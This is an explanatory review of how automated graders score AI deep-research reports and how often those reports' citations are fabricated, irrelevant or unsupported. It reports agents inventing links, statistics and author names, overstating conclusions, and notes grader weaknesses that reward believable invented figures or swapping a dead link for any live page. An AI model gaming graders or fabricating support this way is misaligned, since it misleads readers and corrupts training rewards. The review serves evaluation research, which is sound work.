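# Do automated graders of long research tasks reward plausible citations over verified claims?

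## What does it mean to grade a research report and to verify a citation?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Companies often sell such agents as "deep research". OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early product of this kind, describes a model that can click, scroll, read PDFs, change course in response to what it finds, and run Python code to analyse data. The user asks an open question, such as how the world's wealthiest governments invest, and later receives several pages with links to the sources.

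The agent repeats a short loop to get from the question to the report. In the minimal version in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the model can search for pages, fetch the text of a page, or stop. Each search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and the model writes its report from the pages it has fetched. Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company. Several planning agents read about the subject and propose outlines, which other agents merge and criticise. A separate agent then researches and writes each section, including its citations. Software joins the sections, an editing agent checks the whole draft for repetition and conflict, and other agents rewrite the affected passages using facts and citations already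 in the draft. An error can therefore enter a citation when an agent reads the source, or much later, when an editing agent rewords a sentence without the source page at hand.

If a question has a short known answer, a program can grade the agent by comparing the two answers. Reports are harder to grade. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks leave the grading to language models because reports are long, dense and specialised, there is no single correct report, and experts cost too much at the volume that training demands. Most of the reports in the paper's collection ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a few ran past 10,000. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), from Yale University and IBM Research, adds that a fluent report may not rest on sound research, and that checking this requires auditing a long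 trail of searches and page reads.

A grader is an automated system that scores a report. Nearly all graders of research reports are themselves language models, often called LLM judges in the literature. They commonly score a report one criterion at a time from a list called a rubric, in which the criteria are often weighted. Liu and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a question about improving how language models reason over long texts. Their rubric has four items: changes to the model's architecture (weight 0.3), training strategies (0.25), strategies used when answering, such as retrieval (0.25), and evaluation methods (0.2). The grader marks each item 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not, and the score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the total weight. A report that covers everything except the strategies used when answering scores 0.75. The rubric checks only whether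 the report discusses these topics, not its sources. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, uses a similar procedure in which the grader receives the full text of the report and a single rubric item, then chooses one of four labels, from "Addressed" to "Contradicted".

Developers use these grades in three ways, and a grader's errors have different effects in each. One use is to rank systems. Meituan reported a score of 55.25 on DeepResearchBench, a public set of 100 research tasks, which put its system 0.30 points ahead of the best of three commercial rivals. Random grading errors partly cancel out over 100 tasks, but a consistent preference for one style of report does not, so with a margin of 0.30 points, even a slight preference could determine which system ranks higher.

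A system can also use grades to choose among several attempts at the same question, a practice known as best-of-N. If the grading is wrong, the user gets a worse attempt. The agent in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) acts as its own verifier, judging each candidate answer and continuing to search while its budget lasts.

In training, the grade is used as a reward. The model writes many reports, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes whatever scored well more likely. OpenAI trained its deep research model partly in this way, using open-ended tasks that another reasoning model graded against rubrics. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, point out that the criteria then effectively define the goal. A quirk in the grader that would only make a ranking less accurate can now affect what the model learns to write.

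### From a working link to a true claim

Before a grader can check a citation, it has to identify which claim the citation is for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser without a language model to split a report into sentences and match each sentence to its sources. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it. This convention fits how language models usually cite, but it will produce some apparent failures where the citation was meant only for the last sentence. The result is a list of claim-citation pairs, each with one statement and one source. Six checks then apply to each pair, roughly in order of difficulty.

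**The source exists.** A citation is fabricated if the work or page it cites does not exist. To check this, the grader needs a catalogue or a search engine, and for published papers a lookup is usually enough.

One way to check a citation is to test whether its link opens. Leung and colleagues send a request to the address and pass the link if the server returns the standard success code. Onweller and colleagues require that a program can extract content from the page. Neither test uses a language model. A failed link does not prove fabrication, since paywalls and timeouts also block real pages. A link that opens may also lead to a different work from the one the report names.

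**The page is relevant.** A page is relevant if it is about the same subject as the claim, even if it doesn't support the claim. The grader now has to read at least part of the page's text. Onweller and colleagues cut the page to 5,000 characters for this check.

**The page supports the claim.** A page supports a claim if it states the claim or the claim follows from what it states. The grader has to match names, numbers, dates and qualifications, and the decisive sentence may be anywhere in the document. If the grader never receives that sentence, it may fail a good citation, which is a false rejection. A false acceptance is when the grader passes a citation that does not support its claim. Under Leung and colleagues' instructions, a claim fails if the page contradicts it or does not address it.

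In practice, relevance and support are easy to confuse. Under the relevance instructions in the same study, graders also had to consider whether the page provides supporting information, and Leung and colleagues say this overlap was the most common reason their graders disagreed about relevance.

**The source is reliable and independent.** To check this, the grader has to look beyond the cited page and find out who published it, what evidence they had, and whether a second source has its own evidence or repeats the first. Ten news stories rewritten from one press release amount to one source, and a grader can't discover that by checking each claim and its cited source in isolation.

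A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong. Establishing that the claim is true takes evidence from outside the citation, such as other sources, a calculation or an experiment. For some claims, this takes almost as much work as the original research.

The work required increases unevenly along this sequence. A link test takes one network request. Checking relevance and checking support each take a model call for every pair, on top of fetching the page, and a single long report can contain hundreds of pairs. The test document of Leung and colleagues yielded 624, so the two checks require 1,248 calls. The work needed to check reliability or truth has no fixed limit. "Verified" therefore means little unless we know which check someone made. A plausible citation looks right (it is well formed, on topic, and perhaps has a working link), but nobody has shown that it supports its claim.

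### A finite Taylor series

Leung and colleagues built their document to test graders. It includes the claim "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms" and cites a calculus textbook from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks at Rice University. A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of powers. For the exponential function, it begins 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and never ends. Anyone who wants a number from it stops after a few terms, which gives a finite sum called a Taylor polynomial. The claim sounds right because it confuses the series with the polynomial.

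The textbook exists, the link opens, and the subject matches, but the source doesn't support the claim. OpenStax's *Key Terms* defines a Taylor series as a kind of power series, and a power series as a sum whose index runs from zero to infinity. The source is a standard textbook, so reliability isn't the problem. The claim is false in general, though it holds in special cases. OpenStax's *6.4 Working with Taylor Series* covers one in which the series for (1 + x) raised to a non-negative whole number terminates.

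What a grader makes of this citation depends on what it has in hand and what its instructions are.

| What the grader has | What it assesses | Likely verdict on the Taylor claim |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Whether the report covers the topic | Pass |
| The address | Whether the link opens | Pass |
| The text of the page | Relevance | Pass |
| The text of the page | Support | Fail |
| Other reference works, without the cited page | Truth | Fail |

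A capable language model given only the report might still mark the claim wrong, because its training covered the definition of a Taylor series. But it would be judging the claim without checking the citation, and its training wouldn't help with a sales figure from last week. The two graders in *RubricAtlas* (2026), for example, have no web access, so they can use only the report and their training.

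The address that Leung and colleagues print in their example is for Volume 1 of the textbook, but OpenStax's index for that volume has no entry for Taylor, and the topic is in Volume 2. Perhaps the printed address was shortened. Taken literally, it would fail a strict relevance check, while a lenient grader might pass it because the book is about calculus. If a report correctly described the series as infinite and cited Volume 1, the claim would be true but the citation would not support it.

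### Two ways to favour a plausible citation

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that a report can score well on overall quality even when nobody can verify its individual citations. This could happen because the grader gives credit for surface features, such as many links, tidy references or exact-looking figures, or because it doesn't deduct credit when support is missing.

A report's score can depend on how good its citations look and on how far the sources support its claims. A grader rewards appearance if the score rises when the citations look better but the support stays the same. It fails to penalize weak support if the score stays the same when the support gets worse but the citations look just as good. Either fault can occur without the other. A rubric grader that ignores citations has only the second fault, because it adds no points for extra links and deducts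 none for invented ones. A grader that checks each claim against its cited source, then adds points for the number of references, has only the first, because it penalizes unsupported claims but still rewards appearance.

A grader that doesn't deduct credit for unsupported citations gives merely plausible citations the same score as supported ones. But an agent needs more searches and reading time to make sure that a source supports a claim, and training on these grades doesn't reward that extra work.

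The two faults require different experiments. To test whether a grader rewards surface features, researchers can improve a report's appearance without changing its support and see whether the score rises. To test whether a grader fails to penalize poor support, they can damage the support while keeping the appearance the same. *Time to REFLECT* uses the second design, for citations and for other kinds of failure. A language model makes one small edit that introduces a known error into a report or into the record of the agent's searches, and two human annotators confirm that the error is there and that the original lacks it. In the basic version of the test, the grader scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it scores the original higher, so a tie counts as a failure. This test cannot show whether adding ten links would raise the score of either version.

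Liu and colleagues found both faults in a review of 52 cases in which graders had picked the wrong report. In four cases the grader overlooked or tolerated missing or fictional references, and in another four it mistook organisation, length and formatting for quality. These categories aren't fully separate, since precise-looking numbers had often misled the graders that overlooked bad references. The low counts don't mean that the faults are rare, because a judgment counted as wrong only if it departed from a reference ranking. They derived that ranking from rubric scores from other language models, and human reviewers removed the clear mismatches. For the tasks from DeepResearchBench, the scores covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, so a grader could miss an invented reference and still agree with the ranking.

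## How often do citations in AI research reports fail?

A grader that overlooks bad citations does more harm the more often agents produce them. In the systems that researchers tested in 2025 and early 2026, most links worked and most cited pages were on topic. But between about a fifth and more than two-thirds of citations, depending on the system and the study, failed a check of whether the page supported the claim. The newest systems have been tested less, and most of those tests measured other kinds of failure.

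### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tested the links in answers that ten commercial systems had written for DeepResearchBench. Their program requested each address and, if the server returned an error or didn't respond, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers counted a link as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, since the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it held none.

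Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not open, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all links were fabricated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both and also cited the most, with about 113 links per report. OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 links per report, of which about 10% failed to open. Roughly two-thirds of those failures were real pages that had gone offline, which left 3.5% of its links fabricated. None of the failed links from four OpenAI chat models with web search were real pages that had gone offline, since all of them were missing from the archive too, but each model supplied only 300 to 400 links.

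Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate links more often than chat models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). Most of that difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 links in the deep research group. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than the chat models' average.

The archive method can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page it missed looks fabricated once the link breaks. Some sites show their home page when a requested page doesn't exist, and the program would count that link as working. The program also excluded addresses where the server refused access, because publishers often block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate the rates, so it is safer to treat them as estimates.

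They also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro expert-written questions from 32 fields. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% failed to open, with the lowest rate in business (5.4%) and the highest in theology (11.4%). In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed. The links came from the models' search tool records, which can include pages that the answer doesn't cite, so the figures partly describe the search results.

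Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues packaged their check as a tool called urlhealth and let the same three models call it while answering 435 of the expert questions. A model could test its links, replace the failures and test again. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and a separate breakdown in the paper still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

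A model can also pass this check by replacing an invented URL with any live page, so the tool can turn an obviously bad citation into a plausible one.

All ten systems in the main comparison are from 2025 or earlier. More recent studies suggest that fabrication depends heavily on whether the model has access to sources. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, without a search tool, for 20 references on the subject of each of 1,000 papers. Bibliographic databases had no acceptable match for 12.4% of the references when the model was set to low reasoning effort, and 6.8% when it was set to high. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the matching missed.

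Weaker models do much worse on the same kind of task. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search could not find the titles of 55.4% of the references. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested models that only had to pick from supplied records, and none made up more than 1.2% of its citations in the first round.

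The figure is lower for models released in 2026, so the link rates from 2025 may no longer hold. Model ability may not be the only cause, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether training encourages fabrication.

### Pages that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues ran all three automatic checks (working link, relevance and support) on the same reports, which makes their May 2026 results useful for seeing where citations fail. They gave 14 models a search tool and questions from DeepResearchBench and BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Support ranged from 39% to 77%. Six of the models show the pattern:

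| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links all worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claims they were cited for. A reader who skimmed the linked pages would find little wrong. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced a report with citations for 17% to 40% of questions, and 24% to 51% of their citations supported the claim.

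Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but each model may have answered fewer. They report the percentage of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and several of those percentages (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%) are impossible with 130 questions. All of them are possible with 30. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between relevance and support is too wide and consistent to be due to sampling chance.

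In *ReportBench* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance wrote 100 research tasks based on published survey papers and collected AI reports on them in July 2025. For each cited statement, GPT-4o found the most relevant passage on the cited page and judged whether the two agreed. It judged that 78.9% of cited statements from OpenAI's deep research agent agreed with the passage, compared with 72.9% from Gemini's.

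In one failure, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a method for training a model to write database queries, in which the model gets a reward of 1 when its query returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. The cited paper exists and describes such a reward scheme, so the citation passes checks for existence and relevance, but nobody named Kulkarni is among its authors. Kulkarni did publish on the subject elsewhere, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agent mixed up the two papers from memory.

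In another report, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that cameras on buses and trains can count passengers, and linked to a ResearchGate page titled "Vision-Based In-Vehicle Crowd Monitoring". The page does not exist. The claim is unremarkable and the title is plausible for a supporting paper, so readers can't detect the error from the report alone.

In the same study, citation accuracy depended heavily on the system around the model. OpenAI's deep research agent used the model o3, and 78.9% of its cited statements matched their sources. When Li and colleagues gave o3 an ordinary search tool and at most five tool calls, 31.4% matched.

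### Misplaced citations and one-sided reports

When a citation fails, the agent may have had no evidence, or it may have cited the wrong page. *DeepTRACE*, a 2026 conference paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, separates these cases with two matrices of ones and zeros. Each has a row for every statement in the report and a column for every source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source, and a cell in the factual support matrix is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model fills in the second matrix from the full text of the sources.

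If C is the citation matrix and S the support matrix, two of the measures are:

- citation accuracy = sum of (C × S, cell by cell) ÷ sum of C
- citation thoroughness = sum of (C × S, cell by cell) ÷ sum of S

In the paper's worked example, the report makes seven citations, and four of them support the statements they are attached to, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix shows ten pairs in which a listed source supports a statement, and the report cites only four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. One statement cites two sources, but no source on the list supports it. Another cites a page that doesn't support it, though a different source on the list does. An ordinary check of claim-citation pairs would fail both statements, but a reader could still find evidence for the second in the listed sources.

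Misplaced citations of this kind are common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims were supported by a different link in the same answer, and others only by search results the answer never cited. Some of the failures in Onweller and colleagues' study are probably misplaced citations too.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested public search chatbots and deep research agents on 303 questions, with results as of August 27, 2025. They summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but their lowest result was 31%, for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

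Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58%, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. It made only about one citation for every five statements. The framework also excluded most of the agent's statements as irrelevant to the question, and the accurate citations were probably mainly for those excluded statements.

The questions included 168 about public debates, and their wording often assumed an answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against the assumed view. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of these questions, and Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper to 95%. Measuring citation accuracy cannot reveal this problem, because an agent that cites only sources on one side, and cites them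 correctly, gets a perfect score.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured a related failure in newer systems, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research: conclusions that overstate what the cited documents support. They extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one agent searched all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for contrary evidence or limits. A language model then weighed both sets of evidence and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (seriously misleading). They counted a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement.

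In one report, an agent concluded that generating images piece by piece, as a language model generates words, looked more promising than designs built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two cited papers supported the conclusion, but one also contained a table in which its own model scored below a version of Stable Diffusion on a standard test. The conclusion would still pass a check against a supporting passage.

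Across four sets of questions, the two GPT-5.6 models tested, Luna and Sol, overstated 23% to 32% of their conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. These rates cover only the roughly seven main conclusions in each report, which are the claims most likely to go beyond any single source.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching an agent could do. They capped the number of tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, at seven levels and repeated the checks for two models. At every level, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Support fell:

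| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 42%, is in percentage points. It averages a drop of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model that has retrieved more pages is more likely to confuse which fact came from which page. The results for GPT-5.4 only partly fit this explanation. Its support rate dropped by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, by only 9 points between 10 and 100, and by 20 points between 100 and 150. Steadily increasing overload would not obviously produce such an uneven decline.

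Some of the movement may be noise. The paper does not report how many claim-citation pairs each level produced, and the samples may have been small. For Claude Opus 4.6 at 70 calls, 97.9% of pages were relevant and 61.7% supported the claim, which would match 46 and 29 out of 47 pairs. Larger samples could also produce these percentages, but with only 47 pairs, the support rate would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

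How the study measures support could also produce a decline. An agent that searches more probably writes longer reports, with more sentences that draw on several sources. A sentence that takes one fact from each of three pages can fail against all three, because the grader compares it with one page at a time. The parser also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so longer passages between citations would mean more failures. And if the support check used the same 5,000-character extracts as the relevance check, which the paper leaves unclear, agents that began citing longer documents would fail more often, even when the full documents supported their claims.

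Another possibility is that agents read too little of each page. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and presumably relied on search snippets for the rest. An agent with a larger search budget sees more snippets and can cite more pages without opening them. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which studied a small model that can run on a personal device, found that support depended on how much of the source text the agent saw. Even at best, about 42% of the model's cited claims had no support.

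Errors may also enter when an agent merges several documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked the output of each agent inside three open-source research systems against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, passages copied from a single page had problems 3.8% of the time, compared with 62% for summaries of all the pages that a search returned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because copying is easier than summarising. But in another system, MS-Agent, summaries of one page at a time had problems in only 0.9% of cases, which suggests that merging pages is harder than summarising a single one.

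Hirsch and colleagues then changed AI-Q so that the agent writing the report received passages from the pages instead of merged notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The 5.2-point gain in adequately cited sentences is not much larger than the standard errors of about 4 points, so it is weak evidence by itself.

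Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems that cited more documents overstated more (a correlation of 0.37), but within a single system the correlation was only 0.03. If the number of documents were the main cause of errors, reports that cite more documents should contain more errors even when the same system writes them. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of information overload, although overstatement is not the same failure as an unsupported citation, and the study did not control how much the agents searched. The evidence fits better with errors in how agents read and combine their sources. A better test would repeat the search-depth experiment with reports of equal length and show the grader the full text of every page that a sentence cites.

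### Why the studies' rates differ

In *ReportBench*, 73% of Gemini Deep Research's cited statements matched their sources in July 2025. In *DeepTRACE*, the same product had a citation accuracy of 50% the following month (the paper's text gives 40%). The studies measured different things, and the product may also have changed a little between them.

| Study | Systems | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
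| Rao and colleagues | 10 commercial systems, 2025 or earlier | Links | 3–13% fabricated |
| Li and colleagues | 2 deep research agents, July 2025 | Cited statements | 73–79% match the source |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Public search and research products, August 2025 | Citations to pages that opened | 31–79% have support |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models, up to early 2026 | Claim-citation pairs | 39–77% have support |
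| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source systems, 2026 | Sentences that need a citation | 7–59% have adequate support |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 7 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Main conclusions | 23–93% overstated |

The support rate can vary greatly depending on whether a study counts citations or sentences. Suppose a report has ten sentences that need a source, six of them carry one citation each, and four of those citations hold up. The rate is 67% if we count citations and 40% if we count sentences. Hirsch and colleagues count sentences, so a missing citation is also a failure. Their lowest result was 7%, for TrajectoryKit, largely because the system invented precise statistics and attached them to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality on DeepResearchBench as those of MS-Agent, where 28.5% of sentences had adequate support.

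The studies also treat missing pages differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of pages they could not retrieve, while Li and colleagues counted the invented ResearchGate link as a mismatch. Excluding missing pages would make a system that fabricates many links look better.

The questions and instructions also differ. Li and colleagues asked for academic literature reviews and set a cut-off date for sources. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* were about public controversies. Onweller and colleagues told their agents how to format citations and required a minimum amount of searching, whereas the *DeepTRACE* results came from products as the public used them. Each study also used a different language model to judge whether sources supported the claims, and Leung and colleagues found that such models often make mistakes. Comparing systems within one study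 is safer because the questions, counting rules and grader stay the same.

None of these support rates describes the latest generation of research agents. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, but it gives no rate of failed citations for GPT-6. Its grader looks up sources only for claims that could change its judgment, and it combines the results into a broader score for evidence.

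## What do the main graders look at, and do they open the sources?

In most benchmarks, the grader that scores a report's overall quality never opens the sources. Some benchmarks have a second grader that does, but its results usually appear in a separate column and don't affect the main score. An agent can therefore lead a ranking even if many of its citations don't support its claims. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI's ScholarQA-CS2, where citation support makes up half of the score. Even there, the grader reads excerpts supplied by the agent it is grading.

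### RACE: a quality score without the citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepResearchBench, the set of 100 tasks that many of the studies above used. Specialists in 22 fields proposed the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues grade each report with two methods, RACE and FACT. Both remain in use, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026).

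RACE rates a report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task, a language model weights these four qualities and writes weighted criteria for each one. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads the report alongside a reference report on the same question and marks both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because graders that read one report at a time tended to give uniformly high marks. They took the references from Gemini's deep research agent in April 2025.

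If S is a report's weighted average mark, then:

- RACE score = S(report) ÷ (S(report) + S(reference))

For a question about investing in charging stations for electric cars, the paper's example weights are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose the reference gets marks of 8, 8, 9 and 8 out of 10, in that order, for a weighted average of 8.2, and a report gets the same marks except for a 6 in insight, for an average of 7.5. The report's RACE score is 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 8.2), or 47.8 out of 100. A report as good as the reference would get 50, so losing two marks in the most heavily weighted category lowers the score by only 2.2 points. Meituan's lead of 0.30 points, presumably on this scale, corresponds to a difference of about 1% in the underlying marks.

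RACE's grader doesn't see a report's links, citation marks, footnotes or reference lists. A language model removes them before grading, because Du and colleagues found that long or complicated citation formats can distort the scores. An agent therefore can't raise its score just by adding links, but RACE also can't penalize weak support. The cleaning step keeps any source named as part of a sentence, so an invented "according to the World Bank" would remain and might still raise the score.

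In the published results, RACE scores and citation accuracy were only weakly related. Across all 16 systems, the correlation between the two averages is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems. For example, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 40.2 on RACE although only 39% of its citations had support, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.5 with 94%. This weak relationship probably also explains why, in the study by Hirsch and colleagues, TrajectoryKit, despite its invented statistics, scored about as well as MS-Agent for overall quality.

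### FACT: counting supported citations

FACT checks the citations that RACE ignores. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement in the report along with the address it cites. If several statements give the same fact from the same address, it keeps one of them. A web service then fetches the text of the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement, with only "support" and "not support" as options. FACT turns these verdicts into two numbers:

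- citation accuracy = average over all tasks of (supported pairs ÷ all pairs), with a 0 for any report that has no pairs
- effective citations = supported pairs in all reports ÷ number of tasks

Effective citations and accuracy can rank the same reports in opposite orders. Suppose report A has 40 claim-citation pairs, 36 of them supported, and report B has 150 pairs, 105 of them supported. B scores higher on effective citations (105 to 36), but A scores higher on accuracy (90% to 70%). B also has 45 unsupported pairs, compared with 4 in A.

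Du and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Gemini's deep research agent averaged 111 effective citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90% accuracy. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough total of pairs, and subtracting the effective ones suggests that a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported pairs and a typical Perplexity report had 3 or 4.

Effective citations and accuracy would each be a poor target alone. B has 110 more pairs than A, 69 with support and 41 without. B's effective citation count is 69 higher as a result, with no deduction for the other 41, so an agent graded on that count gains from adding any citation that might be right. If accuracy were the target, A could reach 100% by deleting everything except its safest citation.

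Neither number includes claims without citations. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this gap by first asking a model whether a sentence needs a citation. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that *ReportBench* checks uncited statements separately against the web. FACT also merges repeated facts only when they cite the same URL, so one fact cited to ten URLs can count as ten effective citations.

The number of effective citations rises with the RACE score (a correlation of about 0.67 across the 16 systems), even though the RACE grader has no access to them. This is probably because longer and broader reports cover more of the criteria and cite more pages.

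### LiveResearchBench: is the claim cited, and does the source support it?

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, measure whether a citation is present separately from whether it supports the claim. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, many of which need up-to-date information, and they tested 17 systems on it. For most measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each grade the report, and the benchmark averages their scores.

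The first measure, citation association, relies on the report alone. The graders look for factual claims that have no citation, or one that clearly doesn't belong, such as the address of a healthcare site after a claim about the rocket market. A report starts at 100 and loses about 10 points for every two problems, down to a minimum of 10. The scale doesn't adjust for length, so a long report can score badly even if only a small share of its claims are uncited. This may partly explain why OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which writes very long reports, scored only 30.9.

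The second measure, citation accuracy, uses a grader with web access. It groups the claims by address so that it has to fetch each page only once. It then tests whether the link opens, checks the beginning of the page for relevance, and looks for support for each claim. Wang and colleagues applied this check to three systems on two kinds of task. For market analysis, they found these average numbers of errors per report:

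| System | Invalid links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims | Association score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 77.2 |

Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that ran on GPT-5 in this test, had the best association score of the three systems and the most citation errors. It also attached citations to its claims more consistently, so it may have had more errors only because it had more citations. The paper counts errors but doesn't report how many citations were checked, so readers can't tell from the table which system had the highest error rate.

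The benchmark's main table averages scores for presentation, consistency, coverage and citation association, but not citation accuracy. Association and presentation each make up a quarter of the average, and six of the ten items on the presentation checklist concern citation format, such as whether the numbering has gaps and whether every entry in the reference list appears in the text. About 40% of the average therefore depends on whether citations are present, where they are placed and how they are formatted, and none of it depends on what the sources contain. Open Deep Research had the highest average, 73.7.

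The coverage measure could make this worse. Its checklist includes items such as whether the report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025, and the grader must give 0 if the report says the information is unavailable. The grader must also give 0 if the information is incorrect, but it has only the question, the checklist and the report, so it may be unable to tell. An agent that found no reliable figure would therefore probably score higher by inventing a believable one than by admitting it found none.

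### ResearchRubrics: criteria written by people

In RACE, language models write the criteria and the reference report, and give the marks. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see a risk of circularity in this and had people write the criteria instead. Their benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. Three people worked on each question in turn. All had a strong background in science or engineering but weren't necessarily specialists in the question's subject. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The grader decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

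One question is whether social media has been good or bad for society. Under three of its criteria, a report gains 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, gains 3 for mentioning laws or regulation, and loses 4 for making blanket statements about harms such as anxiety without citations. In the paper's example, a report meets the first criterion, misses the second and partly meets the third, so it loses 2 points. With only these criteria, it would score (5 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.375.

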